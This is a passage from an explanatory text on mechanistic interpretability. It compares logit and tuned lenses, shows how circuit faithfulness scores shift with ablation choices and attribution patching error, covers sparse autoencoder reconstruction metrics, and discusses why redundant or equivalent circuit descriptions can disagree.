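In a simplified example without normalisation, a vector's two coordinates are the logits of tokens X and Y. If h is (2, 1), the logit lens ranks X first. If later layers usually add (0, 3), the tuned lens can learn b = (0, 3), which gives (2, 4) and ranks Y first. The rankings differ because the tuned lens estimates the output after the remaining layers have run, and the logit lens leaves those layers out. Both researchers in the GPT-2 example could be right, because information that predicts the answer might be present by layer 8 and reach a form that the unembedding can decode by layer 10.

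*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes were only 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens had much less of this bias, as we would expect from a method trained to match the final output. The causal tests are better evidence for the tuned lens, because directions that strongly affected its predictions also tended to strongly affect the model's output.

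Later comparisons suggest that the choice of lens matters less for coarse questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested only whether a layer favoured the correct answer, and the logit lens and tuned lens agreed in at least 99.2% of cases for each of four combinations of model and benchmark. But the tuned lenses had only 30 training examples, so they may have stayed close to the logit lens. Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model continue, agreed with the logit lens on only about 75% of steps. In an exploratory test on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant effect from switching lenses on its results.

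Information may be present in a model even when both lenses fail to find it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added vectors to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. For a Llama model, this steering worked 88% of the time, but the right answer was among either lens's top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. Of 14 such gaps found with the logit lens, 13 remained with the tuned lens. The study's tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so one with a full matrix might have revealed more.

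### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with values that lack the information under study. They then measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. For the indirect object circuit, the score is the share of the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" that remains, which the original study reported as 87%.

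Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the model, circuit and task the same and changed the ablation method. The faithfulness score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. One reasonable combination of these choices gave a median score well above 100%.

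Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 100%. Dividing the gaps for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct algorithm is known. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between prompts. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct. Three circuit-discovery algorithms that ablate using activations from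 other prompts perfectly recovered the circuit defined by that kind of ablation, but failed to recover the one defined by zero ablation.

Results from 2026 show the same dependence. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the corrupted input, the definition of a component and the output metric. Mishra and colleagues scored interventions by how much of a distracting detail's effect they removed, with 1 meaning all of it. Knocking out four attention heads scored 1.87, meaning the effect reversed. Patching in activations from an unrelated problem scored −0.04, and patching in activations from one with a harmless distractor scored 0.59. They used these two patches as controls, but the spread in scores shows how much the result depends on the replacement value.

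Some disagreements have a right answer because one method approximates the other. Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. If the output is a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by actual patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Directly patching the heads near the cutoff would settle which ones belong in the circuit.

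### Tools that replace part of the model

Some tools replace part of the network with a learned approximation. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation x with a reconstruction x̂ built from a few features, and a transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP. The prompt and the rest of the model stay fixed. The error is e = x − x̂, and researchers can measure it in several ways that can give different results.

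The simplest measure divides the squared length of e by that of x, often after subtracting the average activation. Like the relative difference between two runs, it can miss an error in a small coordinate that determines the next token.

A more informative test is to run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its loss rises. Researchers often turn this rise into a percentage by comparing it with the rise from ablating x. Suppose the loss is 3 for the original model, 3.35 with x̂ and 10 with x set to zero. Then x̂ recovers (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3) = 95% of the loss. If the ablation instead set x to its average and gave a loss of 5, x̂ would recover only 82.5%. In both cases x̂ raises the loss by 0.35, which raises perplexity by 42%.

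A tool can also add the error e back after the features, which makes the output match the original exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't measure the quality of the features, because e may account for much of the output. Replacing e with the error from another prompt shows how much the output depends on e. Researchers should also repeat any important intervention in the original model, since a fixed e can't respond to the change as the real computation would.

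### When the disagreement persists

If two methods disagree even though the tokens, logits and activations match and the effects are well above the noise, the methods may be measuring different things, or the model's computation may have no single correct description.

If the two tools measure different things, matching their set-ups should remove the disagreement. This happened in the compiled transformers, where algorithms found the right circuit once the ablations matched. Another sign that the tools measure different things is that each account correctly predicts new experiments of its own kind. For example, one circuit might predict what happens when we replace activations with those from other prompts, and the other might predict what happens when we set them to zero.

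When a model has redundant parts, two searches can find different circuits even if their set-ups match. Suppose an output is the larger of two values, a and b, and both are 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it. A search that tests a first will discard a and keep b, while one that tests b first will do the opposite. Both circuits reproduce the output, and no experiment can show which value was the real cause. The fuller description, that a and b back each other up, is correct and can be tested.

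Different computations can also produce the same outputs. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* rewrites DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, as three graphs built from different operations. In fp32, all three match its accuracy and loss to four digits on a pet-image task. We can't choose between such descriptions by testing outputs, but we may be able to by testing intermediate values.

Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by an invertible matrix, and its output matrix by the inverse, changes the value vectors but not the head's output. A claim about one coordinate of a value vector therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

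The most useful evidence comes from interventions for which the two explanations predict different results, because at most one of them can be right about each result. If a serious search finds no such intervention, and both explanations also hold on new prompts, that strengthens the case that the model has several equally good descriptions.

Differences between random seeds are harder to interpret. Duan cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. Each autoencoder may have found only part of a larger set of features, or several different sets may describe the activations equally well. One test is to combine the features from two runs while keeping the same number active at once. If the combined set reconstructs the activations much better than either set alone, each run was probably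 incomplete. If it reconstructs them only slightly better, the two sets are more likely to be alternative descriptions of the same activations.
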